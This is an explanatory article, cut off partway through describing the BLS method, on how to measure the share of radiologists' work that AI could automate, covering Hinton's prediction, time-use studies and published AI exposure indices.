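# Radiologists and AI: how to measure the share of their work that can be automated, and what employment data show

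## What radiologists do and why their jobs became a test case for AI

Radiologists are physicians who interpret images of the inside of the body to find and treat disease. In the United States they usually train for five or six years after medical school. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon do better. Since then, radiology has been the standard example of a job that AI might take over.

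Radiology became a test case partly because nearly every X-ray, CT and MRI in the United States now exists as digital data, which developers need to train AI, as Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN for *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. By early 2026 people were also using radiology to argue that AI can help workers without replacing them. Technology executives brought up the field repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and CNN presented it as an example of AI helping workers in this way.

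### One CT scan, from the order to the signed report

When a patient has sudden chest pain, an emergency physician who suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, may order a CT scan of the chest and enter the reason for it. Before the scan, a radiologist, or a technologist following rules set by radiologists, chooses the protocol, which specifies the part of the body to scan, whether to inject a contrast dye, and how long to wait after the injection. Timing matters for a suspected clot because the scanner has to run while the dye is filling the lung arteries. If the patient cannot safely have the dye, the radiologist may suggest a different test.

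The technologist then positions the patient, gives the injection and runs the scanner. Radiologic technologists are not physicians and do not interpret the images, though people often confuse them with radiologists. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) set Hinton's forecast beside a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage is weak evidence for or against the forecast, which was about the physicians who read the images.

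The scan produces hundreds of cross-sectional images, which together are called a study. The study joins a list of others waiting for a radiologist, who opens it, checks why the physician ordered it, and pulls up any earlier scans for comparison. The radiologist follows the lung arteries branch by branch, looking for gaps in the dye where a clot might sit, and also examines everything else in view, including the heart, the lung tissue, the ribs and spine, and the top of the liver. A patient scanned for a suspected clot may turn out to have a small lung nodule.

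Most radiologists then dictate the report into speech-recognition software. It lists the findings and ends with an "impression", a short conclusion that answers the physician's question and may recommend a follow-up. The radiologist corrects the text and signs it, which makes the report final and the radiologist responsible for it. If there is a clot, the radiologist also phones the emergency department. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a physician in specialist training) often writes the first version, and a senior radiologist checks the images and signs the report.

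A "read" is one radiologist's interpretation of one study, ending in a signed report. The size of a read varies a lot with the type of imaging, or modality. Radiography, the plain X-ray, may yield one or two pictures. Mammography is a low-dose X-ray examination of the breast. CT computes cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles, MRI builds images with magnetic fields and radio waves, and ultrasound uses sound.

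In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If they disagree, the case goes to a third radiologist or a joint discussion. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. Where double reading is used, AI software can take over one of the two reads, which saves a radiologist's time while a physician still reads every mammogram.

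Radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, which are closer to surgery. They watch live images while steering a needle or a thin tube through the body, for instance to sample a tumour, drain an abscess or block a bleeding vessel. Interventional radiologists specialise in this. Other radiologists spend part of the week supervising examinations, teaching residents or advising the physicians who ordered the scans.

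### Five kinds of AI tool

The AI tools are best sorted by the work they leave for the radiologist, and the chest CT example above shows the differences fairly well.

A triage tool analyses the images as they arrive and, if it detects signs of a clot, moves the study up the radiologist's reading list. The patient may get treatment sooner, but the radiologist still has to read the whole study.

A detection tool marks suspicious areas on the images, but the radiologist still has to judge every mark and search the rest of the scan for anything the software missed. Most of these tools look for only one thing. The economist Joshua Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa as saying that a radiologist who wanted AI help with even a modest share of a day's work would therefore have to switch between dozens of models, each for a different finding, such as lung nodules or a broken rib.

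Once a finding has been detected, diagnosis-support software suggests what it is, for example by estimating the probability that a nodule is cancerous or the likely subtype of a tumour. The radiologist then decides whether to accept the suggestion. That can be hard because neural networks, the kind of software behind most of these tools, typically don't show the reasons for their answers. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told Smithsonian magazine that it is "really challenging" to tell whether the software is wrong or has picked up something that the physician overlooked.

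Report-drafting tools differ in how much of the report they write. Some write only the conclusion, after the radiologist has read the scan and dictated the findings. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes one such tool, sold by Rad AI, a company that a former emergency radiologist co-founded. Other tools write a preliminary report from the images, which the radiologist checks against the scan, corrects and signs. In a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said "We're not there yet" about systems that could prepare cases and draft reports across the whole breadth of a senior resident's work. He expected the conversation about roles to change entirely once such systems arrived.

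In autonomous reading, the software issues the final result on some studies without a radiologist looking at them. Developers tend to choose studies that look clearly normal, because these are numerous and a radiologist adds least to them, so our patient's CT would be a poor candidate.

Some AI is also used before the radiologist sees a scan. René Vidal, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN about software that produces a good MRI scan from fewer measurements, so a scanner can handle more patients in a day. This probably gives radiologists more scans to read.

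The *exposure* of a job is the share of its tasks or hours that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not by itself mean that jobs will disappear. *Automation* means that AI does a task and no person repeats it, while *augmentation* means that a person still does the task with AI's help. Triage, detection, diagnosis support and most report drafting are forms of augmentation, and autonomous reading is a form of automation. Replacing the second radiologist in double reading with software is a mixed case, because it automates one of the two reads while a physician still interprets the study.

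### What Hinton predicted, and what he has said since

Hinton made his prediction in 2016 at a Toronto conference on machine learning and business. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff" but has not looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them in as little as five years, because it would get far more experience. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Hinton added that "it might be ten years", which is often left out when the prediction is retold. The data science podcast Data Skeptic quotes both estimates. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* includes his further remark that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

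Gans, who was in the room, separates at least two claims that Hinton made. The first was a prediction, within Hinton's expertise, that AI would come to perform the diagnostic task. The second was advice about how many physicians to train, which depends on what else radiologists do, how many scans people will want, and what regulators and insurers will accept. Gans found the argument compelling at the time and recalls no pushback from Rich Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other prominent AI researchers on stage.

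Hinton has since dropped the advice. In May 2025 he told Steve Lohr of the New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

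Two months later, in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years "with radiologists just checking up on them". He said he was off by "about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. The interviewer calculated that this meant 2031, but Hinton declined to commit to that date.

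He gave his fullest account in June 2026 on the Big Technology podcast. In the transcript, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he gives two reasons for calling it a bad prediction. First, demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use a good deal more of it when it gets cheaper or easier to obtain. If AI helps radiologists work faster, the result may be more scans rather than fewer radiologists. Second, he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. This second reason fits the 2016 advice better than the claim that he had only ever meant image analysis, because if reading scans were the whole job, software that read them better would make new radiologists unnecessary.

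In the same interview Hinton said he had been "way early". He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans. Radiologists would be called in on a few very tricky ones and spend the rest of their time on work such as discussing treatment with patients. Asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he did not know for sure.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton's reply, reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), was about the risk that AI wipes out humanity and did not discuss radiology. The longer of Hinton's two deadlines passed in November 2026, with radiologists still in demand.

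### Four questions that people confuse

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. He argues that a dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe, so the survival of radiologists should make people more confident about other jobs. That inference depends on how much automation radiologists have actually faced. If most tools answer a single question and a physician still reads every scan, healthy employment shows that those tools have not displaced radiologists, but it is much weaker evidence about software that could read a whole scan unaided.

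The opposite mistake, assuming that radiologists no longer do a task because AI can do it, is just as common. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this mistake when he said that the most technical part of radiologists' work "has gone away" and that they now walk patients through their scans. Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* reports that the neuroradiologist Ben White replied that Amodei had "set a new record" for speed in being wrong about how radiology works.

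The sections below divide the radiologist's job into tasks, then cover four separate questions in order: whether AI can do the task, whether it saves the radiologist time, whether hospitals use it, and whether hospitals employ fewer radiologists as a result. They also cover what the rules allow along the way.

An AI tool can outperform radiologists at a task without saving them time. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described a hypothetical example to Smithsonian magazine in which a tool finds 95 percent of the lung nodules on a chest CT, while radiologists find 90 percent. The radiologist would still have to look at the heart, bones and liver, dismiss the tool's false marks, and search for the nodules it missed, some of which a person would catch. Reading the scan could easily take longer than it did without the tool.

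Even if a better version does save time, a hospital may not buy it, because no insurer pays extra for it or because it does not work with the hospital's other software. If hospitals do buy it, the effect on jobs also depends on how many scans physicians order. In a department where ten radiologists each read 50 studies a day and do nothing else, a tool that cuts the time per study by a tenth would let each of them read about 55, so nine could handle all 500. But if physicians also ordered about 55 more scans a day, the department would need all ten again.

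Something like this may have happened at the Mayo Clinic, the large US hospital group that Lohr visited. It uses more than 250 AI models, and its staff of radiologists has grown from about 260 to more than 400 since Hinton's prediction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Heavy use of AI and rising employment can therefore go together, but we can't tell from these figures how many radiologists Mayo would have hired without the software. A famous hospital may also grow by drawing patients and staff from its competitors.

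Answering no to one question doesn't settle the next one either. A hospital might well adopt a tool that saves no time if it catches more cancers, and the number of radiologists could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a wave of retirements.

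## Divide the job into tasks and hours

AI tools do specific tasks, such as finding a bleed on a head CT or drafting a chest X-ray report. To estimate how much of a radiologist's job they could take over, we have to break the job into tasks and work out how much of the job each one accounts for. Labour economists recommend this approach, and Langlotz (2025), the Stanford radiologist who gave the lung-nodule example above, uses it in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*. He defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output.

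The arithmetic is simple. Write *w* for a task's share of the radiologist's hours and *s* for the fraction of that task's time that AI removes. Then, with one term for each task:

share of all hours saved = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

If reading scans takes half the week and a tool cuts reading time by 20 percent, the tool saves 10 percent of the week. If choosing scan protocols takes 5 percent of the week, software that did all of that work would save only 5 percent.

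The *s* values have to come from trials of the tools, and the weights from studying the job. People commonly weight tasks equally, by how important workers say they are, by hours, or by work RVUs (relative value units), the points that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, assigns to each medical service to reflect the physician's work. The formula uses hours, but people often use the other three because they are easy to look up, and very few researchers have timed what radiologists do.

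### The thirty tasks in O*NET

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, lists 30 tasks for radiologists. The career page *Radiologists* reproduces the full list. The table below shortens the wording and groups the tasks. The numbers in brackets are importance ratings, on a scale that runs up to 5. Most come from two Singulariki pages that republish O*NET data, *Perform or interpret the outcomes of diagnostic imaging procedures* and *Prepare comprehensive interpretive reports of findings*. The two marked "about 4" are rounded ratings from Futureproof's *Radiologists* (2026).

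| Group | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Image reading and reporting | Write interpretive reports (5.0); perform or interpret imaging (4.9); document procedures and their outcomes (4.9); review or transmit images (4.8) | 4 |
| Talking to people and taking histories | Obtain patients' histories (4.8); confer with other clinicians about diagnoses (4.8); communicate results (4.8); counsel patients (4.5) | 4 |
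| Procedures and treatment | Treat complications (4.8); perform interventional procedures (4.7); develop treatment plans (4.3) | 3 |
| Running the service | Control image quality (4.6); set protection standards (4.5); coordinate with other services (4.4); instruct staff (4.4); join quality improvement work (about 4); continue own education (about 4) | 6 |
| Nuclear medicine, no rating | Administer radioisotopes; calculate doses; prescribe radionuclides; review requests and choose isotopes; advise physicians on radioactive materials; compare nuclear medicine with other imaging; direct nuclear medicine technologists; plan nuclear medicine departments; monitor the handling of radioactive materials; test instruments | 10 |
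| Other, no rating | Check images before patients leave; set radiation protection standards; teach graduates | 3 |

On a generous count, four of the 30 tasks (13 percent) are image reading or reporting. A strict count would leave two (7 percent), because documenting procedures includes writing up biopsies, and transmitting an image is different from reading it.

Importance ratings don't help much in estimating hours. Among the 17 tasks that have one, the four reading tasks make up 24 percent if we count each task once and about 25 percent if we weight by importance. The two figures are close because the ratings run only from about 4 to 5.0. Workers rate treating complications at 4.8 and interpreting images at 4.9, which is reasonable, since a patient who reacts badly to the contrast dye may be in danger. But a radiologist might read scans all day and treat a reaction once a month.

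These ratings do not measure time, though Futureproof, which scores occupations for their exposure to AI, treats them as if they did. It weights tasks by importance and says that a task people do all day therefore counts for more than one they do twice a year. According to O*NET's *Task Ratings*, the database has three scales, for importance, relevance and frequency. Frequency is the closest to what we need, but it measures how often people do a task, not how long it takes. A two-minute phone call and a forty-minute MRI could both happen several times a day.

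The list's history also distorts it. O*NET once had a separate occupation for nuclear medicine physicians, who use radioactive substances to make images and treat disease. It has since retired that code and sends users to the entry for radiologists, which probably explains why ten of the 30 tasks concern nuclear medicine. Two tasks cover protection standards in nearly the same words. Yet a single task covers the interpretation of MRI, CT, PET (a scan that tracks a radioactive tracer), mammography and ultrasound. That task names treadmill heart studies but not plain X-rays, although Langlotz estimates that X-rays and CT together take up most of radiologists' interpretation time.

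The same entry begins "perform or interpret", which combines two different tasks. Software that interprets an ultrasound doesn't perform the scan. Anyone scoring tasks for AI should split such entries until each one is something a tool either could or couldn't plausibly do.

### Where the hours go

Langlotz takes his figures for hours from two observational studies, one of them in Vancouver. In October and November 2012, Deljit Dhanoa and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had a trained observer follow 14 staff radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals. The observer recorded about 154 hours over 20 working days, about eleven per radiologist, all on shifts that started at 8 a.m. The team left out interventional radiologists to avoid inflating the share of work other than reading.

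Radiologists in one study spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images, according to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013). Another 43.8 percent went to a mix of activities that included supervising scans, performing image-guided procedures, teaching, attending meetings, and consulting with physicians. Protocol work took 12.7 percent and personal time 7.1 percent. Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* reports that image-guided procedures alone took 10.9 percent, even though the sample contained no interventional specialists.

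Schemmel and colleagues studied a neuroradiology reading room, where physicians read scans of the brain and spine, at the University of Wisconsin. Langlotz describes their subject as one neuroradiology fellow, a physician in training after residency. But according to a fuller account in Radiology Business, *Managing radiology’s ‘complex, demanding and disruptive’ work environment*, observers watched six fellows in rotation, in four-hour shifts, over 30 days in 2015. The fellows spent just over 53 percent of their time on interpretation, 37 percent on other tasks such as phone calls and meetings, and 9 percent on everything else.

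The Wisconsin figure is higher partly because that team watched a reading room, while the Vancouver observer followed radiologists through the whole working day, including procedures. If we drop image-guided procedures from the Vancouver day, interpretation rises to about 41 percent of the remaining time, so most of the gap remains. The categories also differ, since the Wisconsin team divided nearly everything into interpretive and non-interpretive tasks, whereas Dhanoa's team counted protocols and personal time separately. The Wisconsin subjects were also fellows, trainees whose cases a senior radiologist still had to review, so their hours leave out some of the physician time behind each signed report.

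Another study had results close to Wisconsin's. Atweh and co-authors had observers sit beside radiologists for 61 hours over three months, according to Radiology Business' *Image interpretation vs. workflow interruption*. Interpretation took 52 percent of the time, interruptions that the radiologists started themselves took 29 percent, and interruptions by other people took 18 percent. Atweh and co-authors counted everything other than reading as an interruption, which is sensible for studying distraction but doesn't tell us which of the interruptions AI could take over.

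All three studies are small, and the Vancouver and Wisconsin observations are more than ten years old. Langlotz notes that the number of cross-sectional scans, mainly CT and MRI, has nearly doubled over the past decade while the number of radiologists has hardly changed. Radiologists may well spend more of the day reading now than they did in 2012, but none of these studies can show whether they do.

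The observers also recorded frequent interruptions and task switches. Dhanoa's team counted an average of six interruptions an hour, and the Wisconsin fellows switched tasks about 15 times an hour, with one switching 84 times in a four-hour shift. A radiologist who takes a call halfway through a scan has to find the place again, and an observer would probably record that time as reading. Software that handled the call could therefore save some reading time too, but an estimate that treats the tasks as separate would leave this out.

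### The averaged split, and what the choice of weights does

Langlotz sorted the activities in the Vancouver and Wisconsin studies into common categories and averaged the two:

| Task | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Perform and interpret studies | 66.7% |
| Choose protocols | 5.5% |
| Communicate with technologists or nurses | 3.9% |
| Communicate with other radiologists | 3.7% |
| Communicate with the physicians who order scans | 3.3% |
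| Answer questions about orders | 0.7% |
| Communicate with patients | 0.2% |
| Other | 6.8% |
| Personal time | 9.1% |

The communication lines add up to about 12 percent. The top line is 66.7 percent, although the average of the underlying studies' figures, 36.4 and 53, is only about 45. Some of the difference is deliberate, since Langlotz says he grouped procedures with interpretation and reporting. Adding Vancouver's 10.9 percent for procedures raises the average to about 50. The other 17 points must come from activities that he counted as performing or interpreting a study and the original researchers put elsewhere, likely including supervising scans. The protocol line also suggests that he reclassified some work, because it is 5.5 percent, while averaging Vancouver's 12.7 percent with any figure for Wisconsin gives more than 6. Health Imaging labels that 12.7 percent "preparation and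 monitoring of studies", so Langlotz may have moved the monitoring part.

This changes what the number means, though it isn't a mistake. The 66.7 percent is the share of time that radiologists spend producing studies and reports, including some work with needles and probably some time supervising scans. They probably spend closer to half their time looking at images and reporting on them. Applying the time saving from a reading tool to the whole 66.7 percent would overstate what the tool can do.

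To see how much the weights matter, suppose a tool cuts reading and reporting time by a fifth and changes nothing else. The last column below shows the share of total working time this would save.

| Weights | Reading and reporting as a share of the job | Saving from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 O*NET tasks, counted equally | 13% | 3% |
| 17 rated O*NET tasks, by importance | 25% | 5% |
| Hours, Vancouver staff radiologists | 36% | 7% |
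| Hours, Wisconsin fellows | 53% | 11% |
| Hours, average in Langlotz (includes procedures) | 67% | 13% |
| Hours, higher reading share that Langlotz also tried | 80% | 16% |

The same tool saves 3 to 16 percent of the job, depending on how the share is measured. Counting tasks gives the lowest figure because a task list has one line for each kind of activity, however long it takes, and radiologists spend much of the day on one kind. Counting would be more accurate in an occupation where every task takes about the same time.

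We also have to decide whether to count breaks in the total. Leaving out personal time raises the top line of Langlotz's split from 67 to 73 percent of working time, and Vancouver's figure from 36 to 39. Either choice is fine as long as we apply it consistently, including when we convert a percentage into a number of radiologists.

### Splitting reading time by type of scan

Reading is too broad to score for AI as a single task, since software that handles chest X-rays well may be useless on abdominal MRIs. Langlotz therefore estimated how reading time divides between imaging modalities. For each modality, he combined the number of studies Americans have each year, the percentage that radiologists interpret (other physicians, such as cardiologists, read some), and an adjustment for work relative value units (RVUs).

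The RVU adjustment is there because a plain count of studies would give too much weight to X-rays. Suppose a practice reads 100 X-rays and 50 CT scans a day, and an X-ray carries 0.2 units and a CT 1.0. X-rays are then two thirds of the studies but only 20 of the 70 units, or 29 percent. If an X-ray takes two minutes to read and a CT fifteen, X-rays take up 21 percent of the reading time. In this example, the X-ray share of units is much closer to the share of time than the share of studies is, but it is still too high.

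It is hard to say how far RVUs are from actual reading times. Forsberg, Rosipko and Sunshine (2017), in *Radiologists' Variation of Time to Read Across Different Procedure Types*, point out that radiologists' output per hour is largely unknown because hospitals rarely record how long a physician takes to interpret and report a case. RVUs also cover only billable services, so they leave out work such as teaching sessions and planning meetings. They are a reasonable way to divide up reading time once we know the total, which is how Langlotz uses them, but a poor way to measure the whole job.

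Norway has much better data on breast screening. Its national programme uses double reading and logs how long each read takes. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) combines these logs with staffing figures from all 16 breast centres. Radiologists there carried out nearly half a million screening reads in 2024, which took 9 percent of their working time if each read lasted a minute. A minute is probably too long, since the logged average was 41 seconds and the researchers rounded up to avoid understating the work.

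So a task can involve a great many reads but take very few hours. The programme called back 7,840 women for further tests that year, and at about an hour each, assessing them took the radiologists nearly as long as all the screening reads. A tool that only reads screening mammograms could free at most about a tenth of the radiologists' time across these centres, however accurate it was.

### How the split varies between practices

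The Norwegian figures vary a good deal even within one specialty and one national programme. Reading screening mammograms took 5 percent of radiologists' time at a centre with ten posts. At a centre with two posts, which screened about three quarters as many women, it took 21 percent. Software that automated the same fraction of this reading at both centres would save about four times as large a share of radiologists' time at the smaller one.

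Langlotz judged that his time data leaned towards teaching hospitals, where radiologists also spend time on residents and conferences. To approximate private practice, he ran his model again with interpretation at 80 percent of the day and all other work at 20 percent. His projected fall in radiologists' hours over five years changed only slightly, from 33 to 35 percent. But he does not report a run with an interpretation share below 66.7 percent, where the figures from Vancouver, Wisconsin and Atweh's team all lie. The 80 percent is also an assumption, since neither of his time studies observed an American private practice.

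AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* offers a little evidence from Jones Radiology, a private practice in Australia with more than 60 radiologists at 30 locations. Over 12 months, one administrative assistant took on nearly 680 hours of the radiologists' non-interpretive work, or about 11 hours per radiologist, which is well under 1 percent of a working year. This counts only the work they passed to a single assistant, not all their non-interpretive work. For the total, the article gives a figure of up to 44 percent of the workday, which looks very much like Vancouver's 43.8.

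The Australian practice shows that managers can change the split between reading and other work without any AI. The Wisconsin team did something similar when it created a "consult" post to keep phone calls and questions away from whoever was reading. In a department that has already made this change, radiologists spend more of the day reading, so reading tools could save more time and communication tools less.

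Interventional radiologists differ most from the average. O*NET lists interventional procedures as a supplemental task for radiologists, although workers rate them 4.7 for importance. Under the rule in O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task rated that high is supplemental only if fewer than 67 percent of workers say it is relevant to their job.

Billing data show the same division, and it is getting sharper. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute analysed Medicare data on 46,533 US radiologists from 2008 to 2023. The share who did any interventional work fell from 66.9 to 49.6 percent, while the share for whom it made up more than 90 percent of their work rose from 4.1 to 8.8 percent (Imaging Technology News, *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists*, 2026).

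An average split therefore describes a job that fewer and fewer radiologists have. Suppose that 91 of every 100 radiologists spend 70 percent of their time reading and the other nine, who do procedures, spend 10 percent. The average is about 65 percent, close to Langlotz's figure. A tool that cuts reading time by a fifth would save 13 percent of hours on average, with 14 percent saved in the larger group and 2 percent among the nine. The average is fine for adding up hours across the country, but a hospital short of people to drain abscesses would get almost nothing from the tool unless its other radiologists could still do procedures, and half of American radiologists no longer do any.

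## Score the tasks with published measures of AI exposure

The formula above needs a value of *s* for each task, the fraction of its time that AI removes. Economists have published AI exposure scores for nearly every occupation in the United States, but these are hard to use as values of *s* because most measure how much language software could help with a job, and radiologists spend much of the day looking at images. The scores also depend on the version used. One version of a well-known measure ranks radiologists near the bottom of all occupations, and another ranks them near the top.

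In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five measures into one rating. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how each measure works. Singulariki's page *Radiologists* republishes several of the scores for radiologists, rounded to one decimal place. Singulariki is a secondary source, so anyone using its figures should check them against the researchers' data files.

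### Early measures: whole jobs and abilities

In 2017 Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They judged 70 occupations by hand, with help from other experts, and then trained a model to reproduce those judgements from nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, persuasion and caring for others. They found that about 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability above 70 percent, according to *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026).

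Frey and Osborne grouped radiologists with all other physicians and surgeons and gave the whole occupation a less than 1 percent probability of automation. None of the nine ratings in their model measured how well a machine interprets images. They listed "perception and manipulation" as an obstacle to automation, but they meant the difficulty robots have in moving around cluttered rooms and picking up oddly shaped objects. The low score is therefore almost no evidence about whether reading scans can be automated.

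Felten, Raj and Seamans built their index from abilities. They took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, reading comprehension and translation, and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether each application related to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET. Adding up the answers gives every ability an exposure value, *A*. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over the abilities:

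score = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I)

Here *L* is the level of the ability that the job requires and *I* is the ability's importance to the job, both from O*NET. The researchers rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores zero.

This is one of the few measures that count image recognition at all, but image recognition affects a radiologist's score only through O*NET's ability ratings, where vision does not stand out. Among the 17 abilities O*NET lists for *Radiologists*, the most important are noticing problems and inductive reasoning, both rated 4.5, followed by spoken and written comprehension at 4.4. Near vision is rated 4.0. "Flexibility of closure", the ability to pick out a pattern hidden in other material, is rated 3.9, although it is about as close as O*NET comes to describing the search for a tumour. The six abilities that involve seeing or visualising make up about 32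 percent of the total importance, and much of the rest would apply nearly as well to a lawyer.

Singulariki lists radiologic technologists at the 33rd percentile on the Felten index but shows no Felten score for radiologists, probably because the federal classification of occupations did not give radiologists their own code until its 2018 revision. Before that, they were grouped with other physicians who had no separate code, so an older score for "radiologists" may be the score for that whole group.

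The early measures also disagree with one another. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Felten's index and another by Michael Webb, who matched the text of patents to descriptions of jobs. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.)

### What a language model could speed up

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published the most widely used of the newer measures in 2023. For each O*NET task, they asked whether a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed to do it. Human raters and GPT-4 each scored the tasks.

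A task can pass this test in two ways. A language model might be enough by itself, or somebody might first have to build software around it. Write *D* for the share of an occupation's tasks that a model alone could halve, and *T* for the share that would also need the extra software. The researchers published three weightings, and radiologists score very differently on them:

| Weighting | Formula | Radiologists |
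|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (α) | D | 0.0 |
| Half weight for tasks that need extra software (β) | D + T/2 | 0.5 |
| Full weight for tasks that need extra software (γ) | D + T | 1.0 |

These three figures are consistent only if *D* is about 0 and *T* is about 1. So the raters thought that a language model alone could halve the time for almost none of a radiologist's tasks, but that a model with the right software could do so for nearly all of them. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) note in *Labor market impacts of AI* that Eloundou's team included image-processing tools, so the widest weighting covers reading scans, provided that somebody builds the tool.

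A *T* of 1 is hard to believe, though. Rounding allows for perhaps one or two exceptions among the 30 tasks in O*NET, but the list includes treating a patient who bleeds after a procedure, steering instruments through the body, and giving radioactive substances. Software would not halve the time these tasks take, though it might well halve the time spent on the paperwork around them. Either the raters were too generous or the republished figure is wrong, so the 1.0 is not good evidence that AI could speed up the whole job.

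Radiologists are at the 90th percentile on the widest weighting. Singulariki gives no percentile for the other two, but radiologists must be close to the bottom on the narrowest, where they score 0.0. The 90th percentile figure that people quote for radiologists therefore comes from the weighting most favourable to AI.

Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang applied the same framework to the O*NET tasks with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the rater, and gave half weight to tasks that need extra software. Their measure helps check whether the choice of rater matters, but it is not an independent assessment of radiologists because it repeats the same question about the same tasks. Schaal's own index is a somewhat better check. AI models scored about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much digital training data exists and how much unwritten know-how the task requires, and the resulting index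 correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's.

### What people already use AI for

Two other measures use records of conversations with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, of the AI company Anthropic, began with the tasks that Eloundou's team rated as possible to speed up, with or without extra software. They then checked whether each task had enough work-related use of Anthropic's model Claude, including requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically. A task with enough use counts in full if people hand it over to Claude, and counts half if they use Claude as an assistant. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each takes.

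Computer programmers rank first, at 75 percent. According to Anthropic, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical occupations as a group, but Claude's actual use covers 33 percent.

For radiologists the figure is 19.9 percent, according to *will AI replace radiologists?*, a Tools for Humans careers page that republishes Anthropic's data and needs the same caution as Singulariki. It comes from three of 30 tasks: interpreting images, writing reports, and documenting procedures. If people used Claude only as an assistant on these tasks, the time spent on them would count half, and the three would have to fill about 40 percent of radiologists' time to produce 19.9. If people handed the tasks over entirely, the three would have to fill about 20 percent. The 40 percent is close to the 36 percent that the observer in Vancouver recorded for interpretation,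 so the 19.9 figure is at least possible.

The score still doesn't mean that AI does a fifth of radiologists' work. A task counts as covered once enough conversations match it, whether one radiologist in a hundred uses Claude for it or all of them do. The measure also doesn't identify who is using Claude, so a medical writer who asks it to tidy up a radiology report could add to the radiologists' score. BLS points out that neither usage measure directly tracks workers in a given occupation using AI on the job.

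The opposite error is to read a zero as proof that AI can't do a task. Tools for Humans describes the other 27 tasks as "fully human", including communicating results to physicians and patients. But Singulariki, using Anthropic data from January 2026, lists communicating results as the second most common radiology task in Claude conversations, after report writing. The task probably fell below the threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory give a clearer example from pharmacy. They agreed with Eloundou's raters that a language model could by itself speed up authorising drug refills, but had never observed Claude doing it. Laws, missing software connections or the need for a person to check the result can all keep usage at zero.

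Microsoft researchers (Tomlinson and colleagues) did something similar with conversations from Copilot, the company's AI assistant. They matched conversations to O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and recur across occupations. They also accounted for how often the AI succeeded and whether it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. Radiologists and technologists both score 0.1 on the resulting "applicability" measure after rounding, but radiologists are at the 47th percentile and technologists at the 31st.

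Both usage measures miss much of the AI used in radiology. A hospital triage tool that searches chest CTs for clots, for example, normally leaves no trace in the logs of a general-purpose chatbot. Radiology can therefore score as average on observed AI use even though it has most of the FDA-cleared AI devices. A report-drafting product that sends its requests to Claude would be an exception, because Anthropic counts that traffic.

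### How BLS combined five measures into four categories

BLS published its AI exposure categories on 27 August 2026, alongside its employment projections. It calculated them in five steps, using the measures by Felten, Eloundou, Eisfeldt, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the one by Frey and Osborne.

1. BLS matched each measure to the 831 occupations in its projections. For Eloundou it took all six versions (three weightings, each with human and GPT-4 ratings).
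2. It replaced every score with a percentile rank, which it defines as the percentage of occupations with a strictly lower score. For Eloundou it then used the median of the six ranks.
3. It filled the gaps. Five measures for 831 occupations make 4,155 values, of which 211 were missing, affecting 75 occupations. BLS predicted these from the occupation's other scores and the broad group it belongs to.
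4. It calculated two medians for each occupation, one across the three theoretical measures and one across the two usage measures.
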